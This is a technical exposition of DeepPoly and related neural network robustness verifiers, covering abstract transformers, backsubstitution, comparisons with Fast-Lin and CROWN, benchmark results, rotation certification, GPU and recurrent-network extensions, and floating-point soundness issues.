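The triangle relaxation of an unstable ReLU has two lower bounds, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. Keeping both would be more precise, but their number would multiply at the next affine layer. In the example network x₇ = x₅ + x₆, where x₅ is at least 0 and at least x₃, and x₆ is at least 0 and at least x₄. Substituting these bounds in every combination gives four lower bounds for x₇:

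0,  x₃,  x₄,  x₃ + x₄.

Each of the four is the largest for some inputs, so none is redundant. In general, a neuron with p positive and q negative weights would get 2^p lower bounds and 2^q upper bounds. Negative weights determine the number of upper bounds because multiplying a lower bound by a negative number gives an upper bound. A neuron with 50 positive weights would have more than 10^15 lower bounds, and the next layer would multiply that number again.

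General polyhedra allow this growth. But if every input has one lower and one upper bound, substitution gives the output one of each, so each neuron's description stays the same size.

### The ReLU transformer

Let x be the input of a ReLU, with concrete bounds l and u, and let y be its output. If u ≤ 0, both linear bounds and both concrete bounds of y are 0. If l ≥ 0, both linear bounds are x, and y takes over l and u. These two cases are exact. For an unstable neuron, the transformer keeps the upper line of the triangle and a single lower line through the origin:

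λx ≤ y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),  with concrete bounds λl and u.

Every λ between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line. DeepPoly uses λ = 0 or λ = 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. At x = l the vertical gap between them is −λl, and at x = u it is (1 − λ)u. The gap changes linearly in between, so the area is the average gap times the width:

A(λ) = ½(u − l)(−λl + (1 − λ)u) = ½(u − l)(u − λ(u + l)).

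The two candidates have areas

A(0) = ½u(u − l)  and  A(1) = ½(−l)(u − l).

The rule is therefore λ = 0 if u ≤ −l, and λ = 1 otherwise. The lower bound is y ≥ 0 when the neuron's input interval lies mostly below zero, and y ≥ x when it lies mostly above. Since A(λ) is linear in λ, its minimum over [0, 1] is attained at an endpoint. When u = −l, all slopes give the same area, and DeepPoly takes λ = 0.

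For l = −1 and u = 3, the rule gives λ = 1 and an area of 2, compared with 6 for λ = 0. The triangle has an area of 1.5, and DeepZ's parallelogram has an area of 3. DeepPoly's shape never has a larger area than the parallelogram, but it does not always lie inside the parallelogram. At x = −1, DeepPoly's lower line is at −1, below the parallelogram's lower side at −0.75. Choosing the smaller area for each neuron is therefore a sensible heuristic, but it does not guarantee a better bound on the network's output.

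The rule also makes the bounds discontinuous. With l = −2 and u = 2, the concrete lower bound of y is 0, but with u = 2.01 the slope switches to 1 and the bound drops to −2. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) points out that a minor change in a neuron's input bounds can greatly change its output bounds. This makes training harder, because gradient descent relies on small changes having small effects.

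Soundness takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose l < 0 < u and l ≤ x ≤ u.

- If x < 0, then ReLU(x) = 0. The lower line is at most 0 because λ ≥ 0, and the upper line is at least 0 because x ≥ l.
- If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) = x. The lower line satisfies λx ≤ x because λ ≤ 1. The upper line is at least x exactly when x(u − l) ≤ u(x − l), which simplifies to −lx ≤ −lu and holds because x ≤ u.

The invariant guarantees the assumption l ≤ x ≤ u for every point of γ(a). Each such point, extended with the true ReLU output as a new coordinate, therefore satisfies the new constraints, as soundness requires.

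When λ = 1, the concrete lower bound λl must stay at l to preserve the invariant, even though a ReLU never returns a negative number and 0 would be a true bound on its output. The linear bounds alone allow y = x for negative x, so γ(a) contains points with y as low as l, which a stored bound of 0 would exclude. Suppose a second ReLU follows, and take a spurious point with y = −1. With a stored bound of 0, the transformer would classify the second ReLU as stable and require its output to equal y, which is −1 here. The true ReLU of −1 is 0, so the transformer would exclude a point that it has to include.

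This argument depends on leaving the concrete bounds out of γ(a). Avaljot Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) include them in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, which makes 0 a valid bound for either slope. Their version of DeepPoly uses λ = 0 for every unstable neuron anyway. They wrote it in ConstraintFlow, a small language for specifying verifiers, to replace hand-written soundness proofs. Their tool ProveSound translates the soundness condition for each transformer into a logical formula and passes it to an automatic solver. The result covers networks of any architecture because the formula describes a symbolic piece of a network rather than a particular network.

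### Affine layers and backsubstitution

For an affine neuron xᵢ = v + Σ wⱼxⱼ, both linear bounds are simply the expression on the right, so the polyhedron represents the neuron exactly. The work lies in finding good concrete bounds. Inserting the concrete bounds of the xⱼ would amount to interval arithmetic. DeepPoly instead uses backsubstitution. To find the lower bound lᵢ, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

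1. Start with the expression e = Lᵢ.
2. Replace each neuron in e that has a positive coefficient by its lower linear bound, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient by its upper linear bound. Then add up the coefficients of each remaining neuron.
3. Repeat step 2 until only a constant is left. This constant is lᵢ.

For uᵢ, the algorithm starts with Uᵢ and swaps the roles of the lower and upper bounds. The sign rule in step 2 rests on the inequality

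v + Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ ≥ v + Σⱼ (max(cⱼ, 0)·Lⱼ + min(cⱼ, 0)·Uⱼ).

Each replacement uses a neuron's lower bound if its coefficient is positive and its upper bound if its coefficient is negative, so it cannot raise the value of the expression. The final constant is therefore at most xᵢ at every point of γ(a), as the invariant requires. The procedure ends because each round lowers the highest neuron number that still occurs in e. It improves on interval arithmetic because contributions that reach xᵢ from the same input along different paths can cancel when their coefficients are added.

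The tightest possible lᵢ is the minimum of xᵢ over the polyhedron γ(a), and finding it is a linear program. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes backsubstitution as a greedy method that solves this program approximately. For a plain layered network, however, the greedy choice is optimal, so the imprecision comes from the linear bounds themselves. The choice is optimal because a neuron's lower line never lies above its upper line for any values the earlier neurons take within the polyhedron, so the neuron can always take its value from whichever line makes e smallest.

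In a network with connections that skip layers, the order in which neurons are replaced by their bounds also affects the result. Suppose x is the output of an unstable ReLU and y is a copy of x in a later layer. When computing a lower bound for y − x, replacing y first gives 0, while replacing both at once gives x minus its own upper bound, which can be negative.

Backsubstitution is the slowest part of the analysis. If each layer has at most n neurons, passing one expression back through an affine layer means multiplying a row of n coefficients by an n × n matrix, which takes about n² operations. In a network with L layers, bounding one neuron therefore takes O(n²L) operations, and bounding all of the up to nL neurons takes O(n³L²). Neurons in the same layer do not depend on each other, so a computer can process them in parallel.

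Singh and colleagues mention that a user can also trade precision for speed by running full backsubstitution for selected neurons only, or by stopping it at an earlier layer and inserting the concrete bounds stored there. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) applies the second idea to CROWN, a 2018 method that uses the same kind of substitution, by substituting each expression through at most v layers. CROWN-IBP saves more computation because it uses intervals for the hidden layers. In the measurements that *Gaussian Loss Smoothing* cites, CROWN-IBP is more precise than intervals and less precise than DeepPoly, though this order is not guaranteed for every network.

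Some variants of DeepPoly may save time without losing precision. In *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, Avaljot Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) still count DeepPoly among the most widely used certifiers of its kind. They built a compiler that turns a short specification of a verifier into efficient code, and used it to test variants. One variant, SkipPoly, matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 networks in their tests and was as fast or faster on half of them.

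### Sigmoid, tanh and max pooling

Sigmoid and tanh are increasing functions that curve upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right. Let g be either of them. The concrete bounds of the output are g(l) and g(u), because g is increasing. The linear bounds use one of two slopes:

λ = (g(u) − g(l))/(u − l)  and  λ′ = min(g′(l), g′(u)).

The first is the slope of the chord that joins the two ends of the graph. The second is the smaller of the derivatives at the ends. With these slopes, the bounds are

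- lower: g(l) + λ(x − l) if l > 0, and g(l) + λ′(x − l) otherwise;
- upper: g(u) + λ(x − u) if u ≤ 0, and g(u) + λ′(x − u) otherwise.

To the right of zero, the graph of g curves downwards and lies above its chord, so the chord is a valid lower bound. To the left of zero, the graph lies below its chord, so the chord is a valid upper bound. In the remaining cases, the transformer uses a line with slope λ′. The derivative of g rises until zero and falls afterwards, so on any interval it is smallest at one of the ends, and the slope of g is never less than λ′. The line through (l, g(l)) with slope λ′ therefore stays at or below g on the interval. By the same reasoning, the line through (u, g(u)) with slope λ′ stays at or above g.

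On an interval that contains zero in its interior, both lines have slope λ′ and coincide with DeepZ's lines. DeepPoly's transformer is therefore tighter than DeepZ's only when the interval lies on one side of zero. For the sigmoid between −2 and 2, λ′ is about 0.105 and the two lines are 0.34 apart everywhere, which is large for a function that ranges only from 0.12 to 0.88 on this interval.

Max pooling replaces a group of neurons by their maximum. If the lower bound of one neuron in the group exceeds the upper bounds of all the others, the output always equals that neuron, and the transformer is exact. Otherwise it picks the neuron xₖ with the largest concrete lower bound and sets

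xₖ ≤ y ≤ max uⱼ,

with lₖ and max uⱼ as the concrete bounds. The maximum is at least as large as any single member of the group, and choosing the one with the largest lₖ gives the best concrete lower bound. For two neurons with ranges 0 to 3 and 1 to 2, the lower linear bound is the second neuron and the upper bound is the constant 3. Because the upper bound is a constant, all dependence on earlier neurons ends there, which makes this the crudest of the transformers.

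### The example network

In the network from the previous section, the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is x₁₁ > x₁₂. The first affine layer gives x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂, both between −2 and 2. Their ReLUs are unstable with u = −l, so DeepPoly takes λ = 0:

0 ≤ x₅ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 1,  0 ≤ x₆ ≤ 0.5x₄ + 1,

with concrete bounds 0 and 2 for both. Inserting these concrete bounds into x₇ = x₅ + x₆ would give the range 0 to 4, as intervals do. Backsubstitution for the upper bound gives

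x₇ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 2 = 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The input x₂ cancels, and x₇ lies between 0 and 3. For x₈ = x₅ − x₆ the sign rule uses the upper bound of one neuron and the lower bound of the other:

−0.5x₄ − 1 ≤ x₈ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 1,

which gives −2 to 2. Since x₇ is never negative, its ReLU is stable and x₉ = x₇ exactly. The ReLU after x₈ is unstable, again with u = −l, so 0 ≤ x₁₀ ≤ 0.5x₈ + 1.

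| Neuron | Lower linear bound | Upper linear bound | Concrete bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₅ | 0 | 0.5x₃ + 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| x₆ | 0 | 0.5x₄ + 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| x₇ | x₅ + x₆ | x₅ + x₆ | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 |
| x₈ | x₅ − x₆ | x₅ − x₆ | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| x₉ | x₇ | x₇ | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 |
| x₁₀ | 0 | 0.5x₈ + 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| x₁₁ | x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 | x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 | 1 to 5.5 | 1 to 5 |
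| x₁₂ | x₁₀ | x₁₀ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

The concrete bounds of the two outputs do not prove the property. They allow x₁₁ = 1 together with x₁₂ = 2, so the difference could be as low as −1. DeepPoly therefore adds one more affine neuron, x₁₃ = x₁₁ − x₁₂, and bounds it by backsubstitution like any other. The first round gives

x₁₃ = (x₉ + x₁₀ + 1) − x₁₀ = x₉ + 1.

Substituting x₉ = x₇ = x₅ + x₆ then gives the difference a lower bound of 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 and an upper bound of (x₁ + 2) + 1 ≤ 4. These bounds prove the property, and the lower bound equals the true minimum.

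### Fast-Lin and CROWN

Researchers who approached the problem through optimisation arrived at almost the same bounds. They found the largest radius ε that they could guarantee for an image by binary search, increasing ε when the bounds proved the label and decreasing it when they did not.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed Fast-Lin in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. It bounds an unstable ReLU by the same two parallel lines as DeepZ, each with slope u/(u − l). *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) confirms that the two methods give numerically identical bounds, although Fast-Lin substitutes linear expressions backwards and DeepZ propagates noise terms forwards. Wong and Kolter derived the same procedure from the dual of a linear program. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) carries out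 backsubstitution with these lines on the example network and finds that x₇ lies between −1 and 3, the same bounds that the zonotope gave.

CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), lets the lower line's slope differ from the upper line's. It sets the lower slope to 1 if u ≥ −l and to 0 otherwise, to minimise the area between the line and the ReLU. DeepPoly uses the same rule except when u = −l. Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with parallel lines on networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, averaging the results over 100 test images, each with a randomly chosen wrong label.

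| Network | Region | Fast-Lin: certified radius, time | CROWN: certified radius, time | Gain in radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | ℓ∞ | 0.00823, 1.5 s | 0.00997, 3.6 s | 21% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | ℓ1 | 1.576, 1.8 s | 1.882, 3.5 s | 19% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | ℓ∞ | 0.00134, 9.0 s | 0.00169, 16.7 s | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | ℓ1 | 0.865, 13.2 s | 1.091, 22.4 s | 26% |

CROWN took about twice as long, probably because each bound needs its own backward pass when the two lines have different slopes. When the lines are parallel, the sign rule affects only the constants, so a neuron's lower and upper bounds share one set of coefficients.

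*Gaussian Loss Smoothing* calls DeepPoly and CROWN mathematically identical, and *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) likewise treats them as equivalent. For ReLU networks this is correct except when u = −l. In trained networks an exact tie is unlikely, but the example network has two in its first layer. Working through it with each rule gives three different answers:

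| Rule | Slope for x₅ and x₆ | Bounds on x₇ | Lower bound on x₁₁ − x₁₂ | Proves the property? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lin, DeepZ | 0.5 | −1 to 3 | 0.25 | Yes |
| CROWN | 1 | −2 to 3 | −1 | No |
| DeepPoly | 0 | 0 to 3 | 1 | Yes |

CROWN fails here because its lower lines x₅ ≥ x₃ and x₆ ≥ x₄ add up to x₇ ≥ 2x₁, which can be −2. The next ReLU is then also unstable and gets slope 1, so the final bound is 2x₁ + 1.

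CROWN does better than DeepPoly on a neuron that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 2) + 2 for x between −2 and 2. The second ReLU is stable, so the expression equals ReLU(x) − x, and its true minimum is 0. CROWN's slope 1 gives a lower bound of exactly 0, while DeepPoly's slope 0 gives −x, which can be −2. In both examples, all slopes give relaxations of the same area, so the area rule doesn't determine which to choose. The best slope depends on how later layers use the neuron, so later methods optimise λ for each property.

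For sigmoid and tanh, the published rules differ more. When the interval contains zero, CROWN draws its upper line from the left end of the graph, tangent to the curve at a point to the right of zero that it finds by binary search. The lower line mirrors this from the right end. For the sigmoid between −2 and 2, CROWN's lines are about 0.05 apart, while DeepPoly's are 0.34 apart. However, CROWN's lines extend slightly beyond the range from g(l) to g(u), so in DeepPoly they would break the invariant unless the concrete bounds were widened to match. Because the two methods use different lines for sigmoid and tanh, the claim in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier* that they give numerically identical bounds can hold only for ReLU networks.

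The methods also differ in the input regions they accept. DeepPoly starts from a box. Fast-Lin and CROWN substitute back to the inputs, which gives an expression c + Σ aᵢxᵢ, and minimise it directly over the ball. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the minimum is the value at the centre minus ε·Σ|aᵢ|. For an ℓ1 ball, it is the value at the centre minus ε·max|aᵢ|, because putting the whole perturbation on the input with the largest |aᵢ| lowers the expression most. DeepPoly, in turn, offers a transformer for max pooling and versions of its transformers that account for rounding errors.

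### A true property that DeepPoly misses

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, give a small network on which DeepPoly fails. Its inputs lie between −1 and 1, and its outputs are

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2.5).

The property is y₂ > y₁. It is true, since the smallest difference is 0.5. The second ReLU is stable, because its input lies between 0.5 and 4.5. The first is unstable between −2 and 2, so y₁ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1, and backsubstitution gives

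y₂ − y₁ ≥ (x₁ + x₂ + 2.5) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 1 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5 ≥ −0.5.

This calculation uses only the upper line of y₁, so no choice of λ would improve the result. The full triangle relaxation has the same upper line, so it would not help either.

Yang and colleagues propose to remedy this by assuming that the property fails and finding where that could happen. The assumption y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0 requires 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5 ≤ 0. Linear programming then narrows x₁ to [−1, 0], x₂ to [−1, −2/3], and x₁ − x₂ to [−1/3, 1]. On this smaller region the upper line becomes y₁ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.25, and a second run of DeepPoly gives y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0.25. This contradicts the assumption, so the property holds on the whole region.

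## DeepPoly in practice: benchmarks, image rotations and rounding errors

How often DeepPoly fails to prove a true property depends on the network, so its usefulness has to be measured. In 2019, Singh and colleagues compared it with AI², Fast-Lin and DeepZ on the first 100 test images of MNIST and the first 100 of CIFAR-10.

### The 2019 benchmarks

The test used 13 network architectures with 610 to 88,500 hidden units. Singh and colleagues left out the images that a network misclassified, so the percentages below are shares of the correctly classified images and are somewhat higher than verified accuracy.

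All four verifiers ran on the smallest MNIST network, where DeepPoly was the fastest and proved the most properties. The other experiments compare it only with DeepZ, the most capable of its three rivals. On fully connected networks DeepPoly was far ahead:

| Fully connected network | Hidden units | Radius ε | Proved by DeepZ | Proved by DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
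| MNIST, ReLU | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 3,010 | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
| MNIST, tanh | 3,010 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 610 | 0.001 | 42% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 1,810 | 0.001 | 33% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |

DeepPoly was also faster on these networks, by a factor of up to 4 on MNIST and up to 7 on CIFAR-10. Singh and colleagues counted unstable neurons on two networks, and DeepPoly had fewer than DeepZ at every radius.

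The large gaps for sigmoid and tanh presumably come from neurons whose inputs stay on one side of zero, since DeepPoly's lines are tighter than DeepZ's only for those neurons.

On the larger convolutional networks, all trained with DiffAI, the two verifiers were much closer:

| Convolutional network | Hidden units | Radius ε | DeepZ: proved, time | DeepPoly: proved, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97%, 5 s | 97%, 50 s |
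| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79%, 7 s | 78%, 61 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37%, 17 s | 43%, 88 s |
| MNIST | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97%, 133 s | 97%, 400 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50%, 39 s | 52%, 322 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33%, 46 s | 40%, 331 s |

On the convolutional networks, DeepPoly took three to ten times as long as DeepZ. A neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the previous layer, so most of its coefficients are zero, and the DeepZ implementation took better advantage of this.

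DeepZ was slightly more precise than DeepPoly in some of Singh and colleagues' benchmarks, although they write that DeepPoly was always more precise than its competitors. At a radius of 0.2, DeepZ proved one percentage point more, which is about one image. It was also slightly ahead on a smaller MNIST network trained with DiffAI at radii up to 0.10, but at 0.12 it fell to 53% while DeepPoly proved 70%. Such exceptions are possible because DeepPoly's shape around an unstable ReLU does not always lie inside DeepZ's. Overall, DeepPoly gains most at large radii and on networks that were not trained to be easy to certify.

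### Certifying rotations

An ℓ∞ ball of useful size around an image does not contain rotated copies of that image, so certifying robustness to rotations requires a different region. Let X be a small ℓ∞ ball around an image. The region to certify contains every image obtained by rotating an image in X by an angle θ between α and β. Checking the angles one by one is impossible because θ varies continuously.

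For each pixel of the new image, the rotation algorithm rotates the pixel's centre backwards by θ to find the matching position in the old image, which usually falls between pixels. The new brightness is a weighted average of the old pixels around that position. A pixel at distance d has weight max(0, 1 − d), and the algorithm divides all the weights by their sum.

The proof has four steps.

1. **Bound each pixel.** Singh and colleagues run the rotation algorithm on intervals instead of numbers. An interval of angles gives an interval of positions, then intervals for the weights, and finally a lower and an upper bound on the brightness of each new pixel. If the position could fall among several groups of old pixels, the analysis treats each group separately and merges the results.
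2. **Split the angle range.** For a wide range of angles these bounds are too loose, so the range is cut into n equal parts.
3. **Batch the pieces.** Each part is cut again into m slivers. The analysis bounds the pixels for each sliver and then takes the smallest box that contains all m results. This box is tighter than the one that a single run on the whole part would give.
4. **Certify each part.** DeepPoly runs once on each of the n boxes. Together the boxes cover the whole region, so if all n runs succeed, the network classifies every rotated image correctly.

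In the first step, the analysis computes the brightness in two ways and keeps the tighter bound on each side. Suppose a new pixel is a weighted average of two old ones, whose brightness ranges from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.7, and each weight lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Interval arithmetic gives 0.24 to 0.77. A weighted average always lies between its smallest and largest inputs, which gives 0.2 to 0.7. The combined bounds are 0.24 to 0.7. The true range is narrower, 0.32 to 0.61, because the two weights must add up to 1, which neither calculation fully takes into account.

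Singh and colleagues applied the method to an MNIST image of a 3 and the fully connected network with 610 hidden units. Each pixel could change by up to 0.001 before the rotation, and the angle could be anything from −45 to 65 degrees. They made four attempts:

| Parts (n) | Slivers per part (m) | Time to bound the pixels | Time for DeepPoly | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | No |
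| 1 | 10,000 | 22.2 s | 1.8 s | No |
| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | No |
| 220 | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | Yes |

The second attempt failed even though its pixel bounds were quite precise. A box lets every pixel vary independently, so a single box for all angles also contains images in which one pixel comes from a rotation to the left and its neighbour from a rotation to the right. Splitting the range of angles into half-degree parts largely avoids such mixtures, but the third attempt shows that the pixel bounds for each part must also be tight.

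The successful proof covered one image and a very small network. It took 66,000 interval analyses and 220 runs of DeepPoly, which together ran for about eight minutes. Singh and colleagues believed it was the first proof of robustness against rotations with interpolation. It shows that such proofs are possible, but we can't estimate from one image how many others the method could certify.

### Larger networks on graphics processors

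Backsubstitution suits graphics processors (GPUs) because most of it is matrix multiplication. Suppose the rows of a matrix Mₖ hold the coefficients of many linear bounds in terms of the neurons of layer k, and Fₖ holds the weights of that layer. Substituting through the layer then amounts to computing

Mₖ₋₁ = MₖFₖ.

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* presents GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly built around this product. Standard matrix routines would waste most of their time and memory on zeros in convolutional layers. GPUPoly instead works out which neurons can appear in each bound. Going back through a layer with filters of width f that move in steps of s, a window of width W grows to

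(W − 1)s + f.

If both filters move one pixel at a time, a neuron depends on a window of width 3 after a filter of width 3, and on a window of width 4 after a further filter of width 2. GPUPoly stores only the coefficients inside this window.

GPUPoly also saves time by dropping a neuron from the remaining backsubstitution once its bounds show that the ReLU is stable, since tighter bounds would not help.

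The largest network in the tests was a residual network for CIFAR-10 with 34 layers and 967,000 neurons. At a radius of 8/255, GPUPoly needed a median of 34.5 milliseconds per image. Of 1,000 images, the network classified 356 correctly and GPUPoly certified 229 of those, for a verified accuracy of about 23%.

That speed was due in large part to training with DiffAI, which produced a network with few unstable neurons, so GPUPoly could usually stop early. On a smaller residual network, which had 558,000 neurons and was trained only against attacks, the median time was 397 seconds, even though the radius was just 1/500.

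### Recurrent networks and speech

A recurrent network processes a sequence, such as a sound recording, one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. The most common type, the LSTM (long short-term memory), updates its memory with products such as σ(x)·tanh(y) and σ(x)·y, where σ is the sigmoid. The graph of each product is a curved surface over two inputs, so it must be bounded by one plane below and one above, and no formula gives the best planes.

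Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, find the lower plane in two stages. They first sample 100 points in the box of possible inputs and use linear programming to find the plane Ax + By + C that stays below the surface at these points and as close to it as possible in total. The plane may still cut through the surface between the points. They therefore calculate the lowest value of

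σ(x)·tanh(y) − (Ax + By + C)

over the whole box and add it to C. The lowest value can occur only at a corner of the box or where a derivative is zero, which leaves a few candidates to check. After the shift, the plane is a valid lower bound everywhere. The upper plane comes from the mirror image of this procedure.

Their verifier, Prover, can also repeat the sampling on four triangular pieces of the box. This gives five valid planes for each bound, and Prover uses gradient descent to search for the weighted average that most helps prove the property. In a worked example with one LSTM cell, the single best-fitting planes give a lower bound of −0.11 on the difference between two outputs, which is too low to prove the property. The averaged planes raise this bound to 0.01, and the proof succeeds.

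Ryou and colleagues used Prover to certify a classifier for 35 spoken words, including the step that turns the sound wave into frequencies. The classifier was right on 80% of unaltered recordings. Prover certified 75% of the tested recordings against changes of −110 decibels relative to the recording, and 46% at −100 decibels. Even at −100 decibels, the largest change is only a hundred-thousandth of the loudest sample, which is less than one step of 16-bit audio recorded at full volume. On a simpler task with ten spoken digits, Prover could handle changes of −70 decibels, about thirty times as large as at −100 decibels.

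### Rounding inside the verifier

The soundness proofs for DeepPoly's transformers assume exact real arithmetic. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round the result of almost every operation. A verifier may therefore compute a lower bound just above zero when the exact bound is just below it.

DeepPoly guards against this by replacing every coefficient w with an interval [w⁻, w⁺] whose ends are floating-point numbers. Each operation rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact value. The linear bound of an affine neuron becomes

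[v⁻, v⁺] + Σ [wⱼ⁻, wⱼ⁺]·xⱼ.

Arithmetic with three significant decimal digits shows the effect. For a ReLU with l = −1 and u = 2, the upper line is y ≤ ⅔x + ⅔, and both coefficients become the interval [0.666, 0.667]. At x = 2 the true output is 2. Rounding up at every step gives an upper bound of 2.01, which is slightly loose but valid. Rounding down would give 1.99, which is invalid because it is below the true output.

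Backsubstitution needs a new rule for coefficients with no definite sign. It normally uses the sign of a neuron's coefficient to choose between the neuron's lower and upper linear bound, but after a cancellation the coefficient may be an interval such as [−0.001, 0.001]. DeepPoly then inserts the neuron's concrete bounds instead. For sigmoid and tanh, rounding can also tilt a linear bound so that it crosses the curve, which happens often when the perturbation is small. DeepPoly detects this and uses the constant bounds g(l) and g(u) instead.

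In GPUPoly, these precautions double memory use, more than double the number of operations, and rule out the standard libraries for matrix multiplication. Many verifiers, including Fast-Lin and Reluplex, do not take them.

Work published in 2021 showed that an attacker can exploit such omissions to obtain certificates for false properties. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes two of these attacks. Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in the optimisation solver that a complete verifier relied on. Jia and Rinard exploited differences in numerical precision between the verifier and the deployed network. Verifiers that propagate bounds with outward rounding are not vulnerable to the first attack.

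### Rounding in the network itself

Outward rounding makes a certificate valid for the network as a mathematical function. But the deployed network also runs in floating-point arithmetic, so its outputs differ slightly from the function's. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for the function but unsound for the deployed network.

This happens because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. In double precision, the usual 64-bit format, (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 equals 1, but (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ equals 0 when the computer rounds down, because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1 and stores 2⁵³ instead. Suppose a network outputs this sum and the property to certify is that the output is positive. A verifier that uses the first order computes the interval [1, 1] and certifies the property. This is correct for real numbers, but a device that adds in the second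 order returns 0.

The problem disappears if the verifier performs the operations in the same order as the device. The first addition gives the interval [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2], and the subtraction gives [0, 2], which contains both possible results. However, the order is often unknown, and on parallel hardware it can change from one run to the next. A sound verifier would then have to cover every order that can occur, which Szász and colleagues argue is much harder computationally. They know of no method that achieves this, despite explicit claims. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* makes such a claim for GPUPoly, which widens every term of a sum to the next floating-point number. The paper states that the resulting bounds contain the results of all execution orders.

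To show that the gap matters, Szász and colleagues built networks with a hidden component that detects the order or precision of the arithmetic. The component changes the network's behaviour in the targeted environment, for example by swapping the predicted classes. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the outputs of these networks correctly.

An attacker has to construct such weights. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually too small to invalidate a certificate whose lower bound is well above zero. They can invalidate one whose lower bound is close to zero, and Szász and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which reordering the operations was enough to produce adversarial inputs.

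There are several ways to narrow the gap. *TAO* (2025) lists software libraries that fix the order of operations, though they are considerably slower and require considerable engineering work. It also lists FPRev, a tool that works out the order in which a given system adds. A verifier could then follow that order. *TAO* proposes a protocol for checking that somebody else ran a network correctly, allowing small deviations in each operation rather than requiring identical digits. Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) examines the question for a different family of certifiers, which rely on a limit on how fast the network's output can change.

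### Checking the transformers by machine

A certificate can also be wrong because of a mistake in the mathematics of a transformer. ProveSound, the tool by Avaljot Singh, Sarita and colleagues introduced in the previous section, checks for such mistakes automatically.

Its input is a specification in the language ConstraintFlow, which for DeepPoly takes about 20 lines. The specification lists what the verifier stores for each neuron (l, u, L and U), the condition that these values must satisfy, and the transformer for each operation. For the upper line of an unstable ReLU, ProveSound has to establish that no numbers l < 0 < u and l ≤ x ≤ u satisfy

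max(0, x) > u(x − l)/(u − l).

An automatic solver can check this for all real numbers at once. If the specification omitted the constant term and used ux/(u − l), the solver could find a counterexample such as l = −1, u = 1 and x = 1, where the line gives 0.5 and the ReLU gives 1.

Backsubstitution is harder to check because the number of rounds depends on the network. The specification therefore includes the condition that the current expression never exceeds the neuron it bounds. It is then enough to prove that this condition holds at the start and that one round of substitution preserves it.

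Avaljot Singh and colleagues tested ProveSound on abstract transformers from existing verifiers and new designs. It proved that correct ones were sound and found bugs in faulty ones. The proofs hold for networks with any number of layers and millions of parameters per layer.

However, a specification cannot run on a real network, because it describes one neuron at a time, while efficient code has to process whole layers as large arrays of numbers, or tensors. Translating by hand is error-prone. For example, a program that multiplies a list of n numbers by an n × n table can match the list to the rows or to the columns. Both versions run without raising an error, but only one computes the right bounds.

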